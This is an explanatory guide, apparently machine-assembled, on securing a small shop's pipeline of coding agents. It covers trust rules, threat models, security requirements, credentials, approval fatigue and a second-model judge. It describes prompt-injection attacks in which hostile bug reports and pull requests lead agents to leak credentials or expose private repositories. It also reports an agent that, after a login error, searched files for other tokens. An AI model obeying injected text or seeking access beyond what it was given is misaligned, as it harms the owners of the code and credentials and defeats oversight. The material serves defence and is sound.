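A session ends when the agent restarts with an empty context window. If a job needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision, through human approval of its actions or another reliable check. Meta partly modelled the form of the rule on one from Google's Chromium browser project. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes the project's 2019 rule, under which programmers should combine at most two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

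The shop's agents, as first planned, do badly.

| Agent | A: untrustworthy inputs | B: sensitive access | C: changes or outside contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Yes, bug reports | No | Yes, closes reports and writes tasks |
| Coding | Yes, web pages and tasks based on reports | Yes, private code | Yes, the web and pull requests |
| Reviewing | Yes, a stranger's words may survive in the task | Yes, private code | Yes, approves changes |
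| Deployment | Only if error messages include what customers typed | Yes, production | Yes, releases software |

The coding and reviewing agents have all three properties. Meta's example of an in-house coding agent meets the rule by filtering everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. The shop can't easily do the same because its bug reports come from strangers, although an employee could rewrite each task. Meta also allows an agent to change which of the properties it has partway through a session. The coding agent could read documentation on the web first, then permanently lose its network connection before it opens the private code. The deployment agent meets the rule if it sees only the number of errors, not the messages.

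The triage agent passes the test, but a hostile report could still persuade it to close genuine complaints about the checkout, even without access to private data. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, writing as simonw (2025), first welcomed the Rule of Two because the trifecta covers only data theft. In a later addition, he objected that Meta's diagram wrongly marks the combination of A and C as safe, and that making an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

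Checking one session at a time can also miss an injection that passes between sessions. Apache Magpie's maintainers describe a hostile report that one agent imports and saves without recognising the injection. A week later, a different agent reads the saved copy and obeys it. Each session might pass the test on its own. The shop's triage and coding agents have the same problem, with a delay of minutes instead of a week. Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

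Human approval, one of Meta's remedies for agents that need all three properties, may be weaker than it sounds. Willison reported in August 2026 on tests that Anthropic had published for Claude Code's auto mode. In one test, 1,053 paid testers each received a single request, mid-session, to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. By Anthropic's count, auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions and allowed about one in nine.

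In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. An Anthropic employee said the company should have titled its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". The result is strong, but even if the attempts were independent, it would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and the attempts covered only 72 scenarios. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious package that looked like a routine part of setting up a project's tests. If the result holds up, the trifecta will be less useful for predicting that an agent will leak data, but the shop can still use it to identify which agents could leak data if the model's defences failed.

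### The shop's threat model

The table below lists the main threats to the shop, using the five boundaries from Jha and colleagues and the extra one between agents.

| Asset | Route of harm | Boundary crossed | Safeguard | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate list of bugs | A hostile report makes the triage agent close genuine ones | Agent–model, then agent–tool | The agent can't delete reports, and an employee checks a sample of closed ones | A real fault stays hidden until the next check |
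| Shop's source code | A stranger's wording gets into a task, and the coding agent adds a weakness | Agent–agent | Tasks follow a fixed form, and the coding agent can't merge its own changes | The reviewer misses a subtle flaw |
| Private code and tokens | A web page tells the coding agent to send them out | Agent–model, then agent–tool | The runner holds no production token and can contact only listed sites | A listed site can itself carry data out |
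| Build machine | The coding agent installs a malicious package | Agent–ecosystem | Only approved packages, on a machine that the shop discards after each job | An approved package turns malicious later |
| Customer records | The coding agent copies real records into a cloud test system | Local–cloud | The agent gets invented test data and no access to live records | Customers put personal details in bug reports |
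| Correct prices | An employee asks for "no more double discounts", and the coding agent disables all discounts | Human–agent | An employee approves every change to pricing | Approval becomes a habit, and the employee stops reading |
| Working checkout | The deployment agent misreads the error rate and restores an old version that doesn't work | Agent–tool | The release program accepts only recent, tested versions | The shop loses sales until somebody notices |

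The last two threats have no attacker, so a team that worked only from lists of attacks could easily have missed them. Yet the price error might cost the shop more than a stolen token would.

The weakness of row-by-row analysis is that each row assumes the other safeguards work. ASD's ACSC and its partners consider it insufficient to study the components of an agent system separately, and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which also looks for harmful interactions between parts that each work as designed. The shop can do a simple version by following one hostile report through the whole pipeline. The triage agent writes a misleading task, and the coding agent builds what the task asks for. The reviewing agent then compares the change with the same misleading task, finds that they match and approves it. One well-written report could thus defeat both protections that the table lists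 for the source code (the fixed form and the reviewer). The shop therefore needs at least one code check that doesn't rely on the task, such as a fixed rule that sends all changes to login or payment files to an employee.

### Apache Magpie's published model

Apache Magpie's maintainers are among the few who publish the threat model of a working agent system. Volunteers run Magpie's agents on their own computers to handle security reports, review pull requests and prepare releases. Anyone can send a security report, and its discussion must stay private until a fix is out, so the agents constantly handle hostile text and secrets together.

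The first version, from May 2026, covered only the security work, with five trust boundaries and five types of adversary. One of these adversaries is a "negligent insider", a well-meaning team member who pastes something private into a public page. The current version covers the whole project and has nine boundaries and eight adversaries. The additions include the "steered agent", which can attempt any command and write to any file that its sandbox leaves open. The maintainers rate the language model as "semi-trusted" because outside text can steer it and it can also make mistakes.

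The document is valuable largely because the maintainers state what Magpie doesn't guarantee. They list 36 properties that it provides and 17 that it doesn't. They don't guarantee that the model will follow its instructions, and they warn that the list of forbidden commands is only advisory and that data can still leak through a permitted website. Each entry also has a label for its basis, such as a project document or a maintainer's confirmation. If a claim was only inferred from the code, the maintainers aren't allowed to use it to dismiss a security report.

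To check whether the threat model was good enough, the maintainers tested a draft on about 40 past problems with the outcomes hidden. Three claims in the draft were so broad that the team would have dismissed problems it had fixed, so the maintainers narrowed those claims. The shop could do the same with its own past incidents. The test shows that the model is consistent with the project's earlier decisions, but not whether it covers new kinds of attack.

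The weakest part is probably the assumption that a competent person will read each proposed change before approving it. Magpie's maintainers state this assumption openly and call this person the final defence. If the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's test is close to typical, this defence will often fail, although volunteers who know their own project may well pay more attention than paid testers.

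### Threat models that go out of date

A common objection is that a threat model describes a system on the day of writing, and agent pipelines change too fast for that. Harnesses can have many releases a week, and any of them might add a tool or change a default setting. Magpie's history supports the objection. The maintainers restructured its threat model on 27 October 2026, and by 5 November they had to update it for tools that had come out since.

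A threat model that describes what each agent can access should survive most upgrades, because a statement such as "the coding agent has no production token" stays true until somebody gives the agent one. The team can then concentrate its reviews on changes to that access. Assumptions about a model's behaviour go out of date much faster. For example, "the model ignores instructions in bug reports" may stop being true with the next model or the next clever attacker.

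Software teams can also keep the threat model as code, storing it in the repository and changing it through pull requests. Magpie's model specifies the exact version of the code it describes. Under the project's rules, a pull request that adds an agent skill for drafting changes needs a matching row in the STRIDE tables, and one that alters the sandbox settings must update the description of the trust boundaries. An automated check compares proposed settings with an approved baseline. It can't detect a setting that a maintainer changes only on their own computer, perhaps to fix a login problem, and forgets to change back.

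Agents can do some of the updating, and Apache Magpie includes instructions for agents that draft, check and revise threat models. This makes the threat model itself a target. Someone whose report the maintainers rejected could plant a comment asking the agent to record that whole class of problem as harmless, and the team would then dismiss every later report of it. To prevent this, Magpie's maintainers require a rerun of past reports against each proposed revision, and they reject any revision that would have dismissed a problem the project fixed. A person still has to judge changes that concern new kinds of problem, because past reports don't cover them.

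Magpie shows that a volunteer project can keep a detailed threat model close to its code, at least for the seven months since May. Nobody has measured whether doing so prevents incidents. The shop could adopt a modest version with little effort by having its CI/CD automation reject any pull request that gives an agent a new token, tool or web address without also changing the threat model. An employee would still have to read the new row, because an agent could pass this check by adding a meaningless one.

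## Security requirements given before the code is written

The shop's threat model limits what the coding agent can reach, but the agent can still write a vulnerable checkout within those limits. Somebody has to tell it which security properties the code needs. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework already recommends that organizations define these properties before development starts.

A security requirement states a property that the software must have in a particular situation, precisely enough for somebody to check it. If the shop wants to let customers reset a forgotten password, one requirement could be "Each reset link works only once." A test could check this by trying the same link twice, but an agent that sees neither the test nor the requirement has to guess that reuse is a problem. "Write secure code" is not a security requirement, because the agent has to work out which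 properties matter and no test could show that it had complied.

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) uses a template that suits the shop. The template records the situation where a rule applies, the check that must hold there, and the behaviour that must remain allowed. The allowed behaviour is easy to forget, but it matters because code that refuses every request would pass any test that only looks for successful attacks.

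### How often agents write vulnerable code without help

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, started with 150 real vulnerabilities. They made 450 tasks by removing the function, file or larger part of the project that had contained each one, and asked agents to rewrite the missing code from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and resisted attack. The six models produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure on only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 did best.

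These figures probably overstate the danger of ordinary code, because every task comes from code where someone had already made a security mistake. On short Python tasks, Guo and colleagues found that about 80% of the working code from three agents was secure without any help. On new features for real Python projects, the figure for one of the same agents was 13.5%. The rate depends so much on the task that the shop can't use any single percentage to predict its own results.

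Whether an agent writes secure code also depends on the code already in the repository. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents two versions of each of 20 tasks in C and C++ projects. The versions differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower on average. The problem affected all five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For example, an agent adding a password reset to an online shop may well repeat a flaw from the existing login page.

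### Capability failures and specification failures

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, distinguishes two explanations for results like these. In a capability failure, the model can't write the secure version, and a better model might fix this. In a specification failure, the model can write it, but nobody told it that the security property was required, so a better description of the task could fix the problem immediately.

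There is good evidence that models often write security flaws that they can identify or fix when prompted. Sun and colleagues asked three models to look for bugs in vulnerable code the models had just written, and they identified the exact flaw 69.9% of the time. Guo and colleagues showed agents the security tests that their code had failed, and the agents fixed 85.7% of the flaws. But in a new session, the agents wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts, about as often as agents that had never seen the earlier failure (27.5%).

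The types of flaw in Wu and colleagues' results also suggest specification failures. Across the six models, the code both worked and was secure on 34.3% of memory-safety tasks, where the protection is usually a local check that careful programmers include anyway. The figure was 0.7% on tasks about exposing private information. An agent can't tell from the code alone which facts a company wants to keep private.

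Many failures happen even though the model tried to prevent them. In *DualGauge*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined ten cases in which a program had failed to control its input properly. In nine, the model had written a protection that looked reasonable but didn't stop the attack. Telling that model to "validate the input" wouldn't have helped much.

### Farinha's experiments

Farinha used an earlier security manual of their own to test whether stating the requirements helps. A database holds the manual's requirements, and an MCP server makes them available to agents. The agent sends the server the text of its task and a risk level from 1 to 3. The server matches words in the task to areas such as input validation, then returns the requirements for those areas, filtered by risk level. An organization would normally choose the level for each application, but the benchmarks don't classify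 their tasks by risk, so Farinha used level 2 throughout.

The server's replies contain no solutions or example code. For a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers, the server returned 15 basic requirements, including general validation of external input. The agent then wrote code that rejected any position in the sequence above 100,000. Without the requirements, it set no upper limit, and a test with position 10¹⁵ timed out after 60 seconds.

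Farinha used two benchmarks. DualGauge has short programming tasks, and a language model judges whether the code passes each test. Farinha ran 59 of its Python tasks with Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.7. BaxBench has the model write the complete server side of a web application, then attacks the result with real exploits. When *BaxBench* appeared in 2025, 62% of the best model's programs worked, and the researchers could exploit, on average, about half of each model's working programs. Farinha ran BaxBench's 28 scenarios on Claude Opus 4.5, with one request per scenario. A separate agent had retrieved the requirements and added the relevant ones to the prompt.

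| Measure | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passed all security tests | 26 of 59 (44.1%) | 46 of 59 (78.0%) |
| DualGauge: passed all functional tests | 25 of 59 (42.4%) | 20 of 59 (33.9%) |
| DualGauge: passed both | 12 of 59 (20.3%) | 18 of 59 (30.5%) |
| BaxBench: passed the functional tests | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench: no successful exploit, among those that worked | 17 of 26 (65%) | 18 of 21 (86%) |
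| BaxBench: worked, with no successful exploit | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

The security gain on DualGauge is very unlikely to be due to chance, since 23 tasks went from failing to passing and only three went from passing to failing. The gains in code that was both working and secure could easily be due to chance. On this joint measure, eight DualGauge tasks improved and two got worse (p = 0.109), while six BaxBench tasks improved and five got worse.

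Farinha also tried a BaxBench prompt that lists the weaknesses the benchmark tests for, information no real developer would have in advance. With that prompt, 85% of the working programs resisted the exploits, about the same as with Farinha's requirements. But more programs worked, so 23 of 28 both worked and resisted the exploits.

### Strict code and lenient tests

The 86% on BaxBench looks impressive partly because fewer programs worked. The number of working but vulnerable programs fell from nine to three, while the number of working programs fell by five. Six programs that had worked without the requirements failed with them. Two of these had ordinary bugs, such as a library that wasn't installed. In the other four, the code was stricter than the test expected:

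- It refused to start with the benchmark's 11-character secret key.
- It required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1".
- It rejected a request that included a field missing from the specification.
- It rejected a request that didn't declare its content type.

The same happened on DualGauge, where 17 of the 23 tasks that became secure failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributes seven of these failures to code that enforced a requirement the test didn't allow for.

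The tests account for only part of this. Refusing "pass1" as a password is sensible, but a shop that starts rejecting requests with an extra field could lock out customers whose phones run an older version of its app. Farinha later reran the agent-written BaxBench programs on tests with more realistic passwords, keys and card numbers. Programs written with the requirements then came out ahead in one web framework, with 20 working and secure against 17, and level in the other, at 19 each. Farinha designed this comparison after seeing the first results, and the differences are still small enough to be chance.

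### What the experiments leave uncertain

Each experiment used one model and generated one solution per task. With 28 scenarios, Farinha estimates that the study had only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 percentage points on the joint measure. So the flat result on BaxBench doesn't show that security requirements are ineffective.

Farinha also worked alone in writing the requirements and attributing the failures. No outside experts had reviewed the content, and nobody checked that the server chose the right requirements for each task. Of the 59 DualGauge tasks, 33 had already appeared in trial runs while Farinha was adjusting the instructions. The manual and server are public and predate the trials, so Farinha probably didn't fit the requirements to the tests. The DualGauge judge also made some mistakes. In two tasks, it marked every security test as passed even though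 the code hadn't run.

A bigger problem is that Farinha didn't test a simple reminder to write secure code. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task, asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". This raised the share of working and secure code by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three of the four models, but by only 1.1 for the fourth. In BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Farinha quotes, 56% of programs were working and secure without a reminder, 66% with a general one and 69% with the list of tested weaknesses. Some of Farinha's security gain may therefore have come simply from mentioning security.

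### How specific a requirement has to be

Guo and colleagues compared reminders with requirements by giving three agents increasingly specific advice and counting how often the agents wrote code that worked but was vulnerable.

| Advice given to the agent | Working but vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| A one-line security reminder | 25.3% |
| All 218 principles from an OWASP checklist | 24.2% |
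| Only the principles relevant to the flaw | 23.3% |
| The relevant principle, restated for this type of code | 16.7% |
| What the code for this task must check | 6.9% |

Only the last two made a difference that Guo and colleagues could distinguish from chance. The reminder did much less in their tests than in Wu and colleagues', perhaps because all three agents ran on a smaller model, Qwen3.6. In both studies, a reminder wasn't enough. Most of Wu and colleagues' tasks remained insecure with it, and private information was still among the worst categories.

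Guo and colleagues' system, PRECEPT, studies an agent's failures and then rewrites general principles for types of code. With these principles, at least 97% of the working code that agents wrote on short tasks was secure, and they produced no less working code. On real projects, the principles made no measurable difference. Avoiding about half of the failures that the team examined there required knowing how the particular project handles security. The agents also made a median of 108 tool calls per task and rarely went back to the principles after they started editing.

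Specific advice can also do harm. One of PRECEPT's rules, learned from tasks about private data, was to fill in templates with a function that broke another kind of template. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) recommends explicit security instructions, but warns that agents may follow an insecure specification too literally if users include technical details they don't understand.

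### Three requirements for the password reset

The shop can't write detailed requirements for every small change, but it can for sensitive features such as this one. The time limit and password length below are the shop's own choices.

| Requirement | What must still work | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The reset page gives the same reply whether or not an email address belongs to a customer. | A real customer receives the email. | Enter a registered and an unregistered address, and compare the replies. |
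| A reset link works once, within 30 minutes, and only for the account that requested it. | A customer whose link has expired can request another. | Use one link twice, use another after 31 minutes, and try to change a different customer's password with a third. The second use and the other two attempts must change nothing. |
| A new password has at least 15 characters and isn't on the shop's list of common passwords. | Customers can use spaces and symbols, and can paste a password. | Try one with 14 characters, a long one from the list, and an acceptable one. Only the last may succeed. |

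The rule about identical replies matters because without it a stranger could use the page to find out who shops there. Wu and colleagues' models almost never followed this sort of policy unless somebody stated it.

Each check specifies an attack and a result that must not happen, as DualGauge's security tests do, and leaves the agent free to choose the defence. An employee should write the checks before the agent starts and keep them where it can't read or change them. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) finalises its test suite before the coding agent begins and hides it from the agent. The employee also needs to update any older test that logs in with a short password, or correct code will fail it.

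The security requirements belong in the task description, since an agent may not reopen a separate handbook halfway through a long job. An employee should add them, because the triage agent's text may include words from a stranger. The shop should also fix any known flaws in its login code before handing over the task, so that the agent doesn't copy them.

These three requirements still leave gaps. None stops a stranger from requesting a thousand reset emails for the same customer, and the first check would miss a page that takes longer to reply when an account exists. Farinha's much longer list had gaps too. In one BaxBench scenario, the server returned 41 requirements, but none covered search patterns that take a very long time to process, and the program failed the test for such patterns with or without the requirements.

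## Permissions and credentials

The requirements for the password reset cover the code that the coding agent writes, but not what the agent can do while writing it. An agent with the wrong token could alter live customer records while it works. To control the agent's actions, the shop uses identities, credentials and permissions, which people often confuse with one another.

An identity is the name a system uses for a person or program, such as "triage agent". A credential is what the person or program presents to get access, such as a password or token. A permission is a rule about what the person or program may do, such as "may label bug reports". In an office building, the identity is an employee's entry in the staff list, the credential is the badge, and the permissions determine which doors the badge opens.

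An agent's identity, token and permissions can each go wrong while the other two are fine. If a thief copies the triage agent's token, the shop has to cancel the token but may not need to change the agent's permissions. If the triage agent can edit code but shouldn't, a new token with the same permissions won't help. And if the triage and coding agents share one identity, each gets the permissions of both.

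### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Most coding agents have far more access than their task requires because of how people start them. When a programmer launches an agent from the command line, it runs under the programmer's own account, so it can read every file the programmer can read and use every login saved on the machine. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program gets its permissions from its surroundings and never has to specify which one it is using for a particular action. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, warns that an agent with a local user account can impersonate the user and act with the user's broad access.

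Agents use the credentials they find. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings and files for other tokens, though nobody had attacked it. A fixed script would have stopped at the error, but the agent treated the missing permission as a problem to solve.

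When an attacker is involved, ambient authority creates confused deputies. Norm Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), with a story about a compiler on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also tell it where to save debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was in the same folder, as the destination. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

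Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the system's owner and the customer, and could not specify which to use for each file. The operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file.

*GitInject* (2026), a study of prompt injection in CI/CD, describes a case in which a coding agent called Cline followed a request in a public bug report and exposed its owner's private repositories to anyone who could read the report. The agent had access to repositories that the person who filed the report couldn't open.

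### Capabilities

Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that names one object and what the holder may do with it, such as "write to this output file". A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file along with the request. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not provide one, and the compiler would use its own capability only for the statistics.

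The holder of a capability can pass on a weaker version but never a stronger one. If an employee has permissions *P*₀, passes *P*₁ to an agent, and the agent passes *P*₂ to a helper, then *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁ ⊆ *P*₀. The shop's coding agent might hold "read and change the checkout code for one hour" and give a search program "read the checkout code for ten minutes". Even if a comment in the code misleads the search program, the program can't change anything.

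A language model weakens one part of Hardy's solution. The compiler was ordinary code, so it would reliably use the customer's capability for the customer's file. An agent with two capabilities uses the same model to choose between them and to read strangers' text, so a prompt injection can make it choose the wrong one. The harness should therefore make the choice. When a stranger's bug report starts a job, the harness can supply only a token for labelling that report, so the agent has no second token to misuse.

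Capabilities have practical drawbacks too. Saltzer and Schroeder compared them to tickets, and warned that it is hard to find out who holds a ticket or to withdraw one that has been passed around. A list of permitted users kept by the service avoids both problems.

Many current systems mix the two approaches by keeping a list of permissions at the service and issuing tokens that carry some of them. NIST points to newer standards that bring such tokens closer to capabilities. With Rich Authorization Requests, a program can ask for a specific action instead of a broad category of access. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, are meant to narrow permissions as one person or agent delegates to the next. The shop doesn't need to wait for these, because an ordinary token that covers one repository and a few actions gives it much of the benefit.

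### Asking the user each time

A coding agent with a narrow token still has to run commands in its copy of the repository, and some of them could destroy a day's work. To decide which actions to allow, a harness can ask the user about each one, apply fixed rules, or have a second model judge.

Asking the user would be the safest of these options if people read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them, and an earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. They may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach.

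In an Anthropic experiment, only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The refusal rate fell during the session, from about 17% early on to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve too many requests stop reading them. Programmers working on their own projects might do better, since the testers had none of their own code at stake, but the decline over a session would worry any team that relies on approvals.

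NIST compares the problem of agents asking for permission too often to an older attack on logins. Many companies confirm each login by sending a request to the employee's phone. Attackers who have stolen the password send so many of these requests that the employee eventually taps "approve". An agent that asks too often trains its user to do the same, even with no attacker involved.

The obvious remedy is for agents to ask permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that putting Claude Code in a sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use, because the agent had to ask only to go beyond the sandbox's limits. Anthropic didn't report whether people read the remaining requests more carefully, although the drop from 17% to 5% gives some reason to expect it.

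### Fixed rules

The harness applies fixed rules consistently, however many tool calls the agent makes. It compares each call with a list and allows it, blocks it or passes it on for a decision. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, always allows tools that only read or search files, and it allows edits inside the project folder because the programmer can undo them.

A short rule can permit much more than its author intended. Python is a general-purpose programming language, so a rule that allows any command starting with "python" allows almost anything. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% have rules for languages such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission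 requests switched off. Approval fatigue therefore also weakens the fixed rules, because people who are tired of answering requests write rules that approve commands automatically.

Auto mode ignores such broad allow rules. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete. Lists of forbidden commands have the same weakness, since a different command can usually achieve the same result. Forbidding commands still helps prevent accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong folder will probably use the ordinary delete command.

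Rules also don't account for what the user asked for. The same command to delete a branch (a separate line of work in a repository) could be what the user requested, or a serious mistake if the user meant a different branch.

### A second model as judge

In auto mode, a second model makes this kind of permission decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they can't sway the decision, and the tool output because it can contain injected text. If a web page has tricked the agent into sending a password file to a stranger, the second model receives only the pending tool call and the user's messages, which never mention that destination.

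The judge works in two stages. A fast first stage gives a yes or no answer and leans towards blocking. Whatever it flags goes to a second stage, which reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic tested an early version on three sets of actions.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees' agents | Blocked 8.5% of harmless actions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
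| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 6.6% | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 1.8% | Missed 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system usable but less safe. At 1,000 tool calls a day, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 85, and users would soon switch it off. With both stages, the system would wrongly block about four, but the judge would miss more than twice as many overreaching actions. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

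In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. A better judge could make fewer such errors, but some requests are so vague that a colleague would have to ask what the user meant.

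Later results were better, though on different tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The judge missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only six of those 116. Having a typical tester check everything the judge allowed would therefore have stopped very few additional dangerous commands.

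Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

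The shop can use all three methods for different decisions. Fixed rules suit actions that are always acceptable, such as reading the project's files, or never acceptable, such as turning off the logs. The second model can judge the commands in between. Employees should approve only a few important things, such as a plan or a release, which they will probably read. None of the three methods will be right every time, so Anthropic also argues for fixed limits on an agent's files, network and commands, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). How much damage a mistaken approval can do depends largely on what the agent's credentials allow.

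### A separate identity for each agent

The four agents could all use the login of the programmer who set them up. NIST says that giving agents personal or company credentials has quickly become common, and that nobody can then tell who did what. If a bad release appears under the programmer's name, the programmer can't prove that an agent made it.

In February 2026, four NIST employees proposed a project on this problem. Their paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked for comments on how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the project doesn't cover outside agents from untrusted sources. It would cover the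 shop's four agents, but not a shopping agent that a customer sends to the website.

*Back to the Future* draws on those comments. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the identity of the person or system that operates it. According to the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, ordinary staff accounts fit agents badly because companies designed the accounts for people who stay for years, while an agent may exist for a few minutes and act for many users at once. The coalition proposes a unique, short-lived identity for each agent.

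An agent often acts for a particular employee, but the two should not share a password. With OAuth 2.0, an established standard for delegating access, the employee approves a limited request and the agent receives its own token. A well-designed service then allows only what both the employee and the agent are permitted to do. A trainee can't use the deployment agent to release software they aren't allowed to release themselves, and the agent doesn't gain access to the payroll when a manager who has that access uses it. When a stranger's bug report starts the job, no employee has delegated anything, so the triage agent should have only its own small set of permissions.

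Somebody also has to decide what belongs in *A*. Surace, quoted in an Enterprise Security Tech report on government guidance, says every agent should have a human owner who approves what it can do and which systems it can access. In a small company, one programmer could own all four agents.

A common objection is that verifying an agent's identity solves the wrong problem. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies argued in response to NIST's post that, even after verifying who an agent is, a system should check whether it has recognised authority for each consequential action. He has a point, because a deceived coding agent can still misuse a valid identity and token. Separate identities make it possible to give each agent different permissions and trace what it did, but they don't improve its decisions.

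### What a short-lived token is worth

Many teams give an agent a token that lasts for months because that is the quickest way to get it working. NIST warns that such tokens often end up unprotected in settings files and logs.

Suppose the shop has 40 repositories and gives the coding agent a token that covers all of them for 90 days. One way to measure the exposure is to multiply the number of repositories by the number of hours:

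40 repositories × 90 days × 24 hours = 86,400 repository-hours

Replacing a 90-day token for 40 repositories with a one-hour token for one repository cuts exposure from 86,400 repository-hours to one. The shorter lifetime reduces exposure by a factor of 2,160, and the smaller number of repositories reduces it by a factor of 40.

Shortening a token's lifetime and limiting it to one repository protect in different ways. If a thief finds the token in a log a week later, a one-hour token has expired, but a 90-day token still works for another 83 days. A short lifetime does little against a thief who uses the token immediately, since copying a repository takes only minutes. Limiting the token to one repository helps in both cases because the thief can't reach the other 39.

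Repository-hours also don't measure what a token allows. An hour of permission to change the checkout code is more dangerous than a month of permission to read the help pages. The figure of one repository-hour also covers only one task. If the coding agent did 150 one-hour tasks a day, its tokens would add up to 13,500 repository-hours over the same 90 days, which is still less than a sixth of 86,400. An attacker who controlled the agent the whole time could use all 13,500.

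The benefit disappears if the agent can request a new token for any repository at any time. A separate program has to check each request against the agent's task before issuing a token. That program needs lasting access to all 40 repositories, so the shop must protect it better than the tokens it issues and keep it off the machines where agents run.

Here is how the shop might set up the four agents. The time limits are its own choices.

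| Agent | What its token allows | Lifetime | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Label or close one bug report and write one task | 10 minutes | Read or change code |
| Coding | Read one repository, write to a new branch and open a pull request | 1 hour | Merge the change or open other repositories |
| Reviewing | Read one pull request, then comment on it and approve or return it | 30 minutes | Edit the code it reviews |
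| Deployment | Ask the release program to install or restore an approved version | One release | Log in to the production machines |

A one-hour token may expire before a long coding job finishes. The program that issued it can renew it while the task is open, but renewal is more work to build than a 90-day token and adds another part to the pipeline that can break.

Some standards, such as Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), require a program to prove that it holds a matching secret key each time it uses a token, so a stolen token doesn't work on its own. However, an agent that holds both the token and the key can still use them on an attacker's behalf. It is safer to keep credentials away from the agent, for example by having a separate program add them to approved requests, as Anthropic does for code repositories in the web version of Claude Code.

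### Public bug reports and the secrets in CI/CD

Security researchers twice demonstrated in 2026 the risks of running agents without these separations. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) notes that agents in CI/CD often have access to tokens and other secrets. On a public project, they may also read text written by anyone.

In April, the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he called "Comment and Control", which he found with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Text in a pull request or bug report led the agents to reveal credentials through GitHub itself. Anthropic's and Google's agents started automatically when the text arrived, but an employee had to assign the bug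 report to GitHub's agent.

Guan blamed the design, which put powerful tools and secrets "in the same runtime that processes untrusted user input". All three companies confirmed the findings, but Guan thought their fixes left the main problem in place. Google added warnings to the agent's instructions and left its tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one tool, although an agent that only reviews code for security flaws needed a much shorter list of allowed tools. GitHub classified the problem as a known limitation of its architecture.

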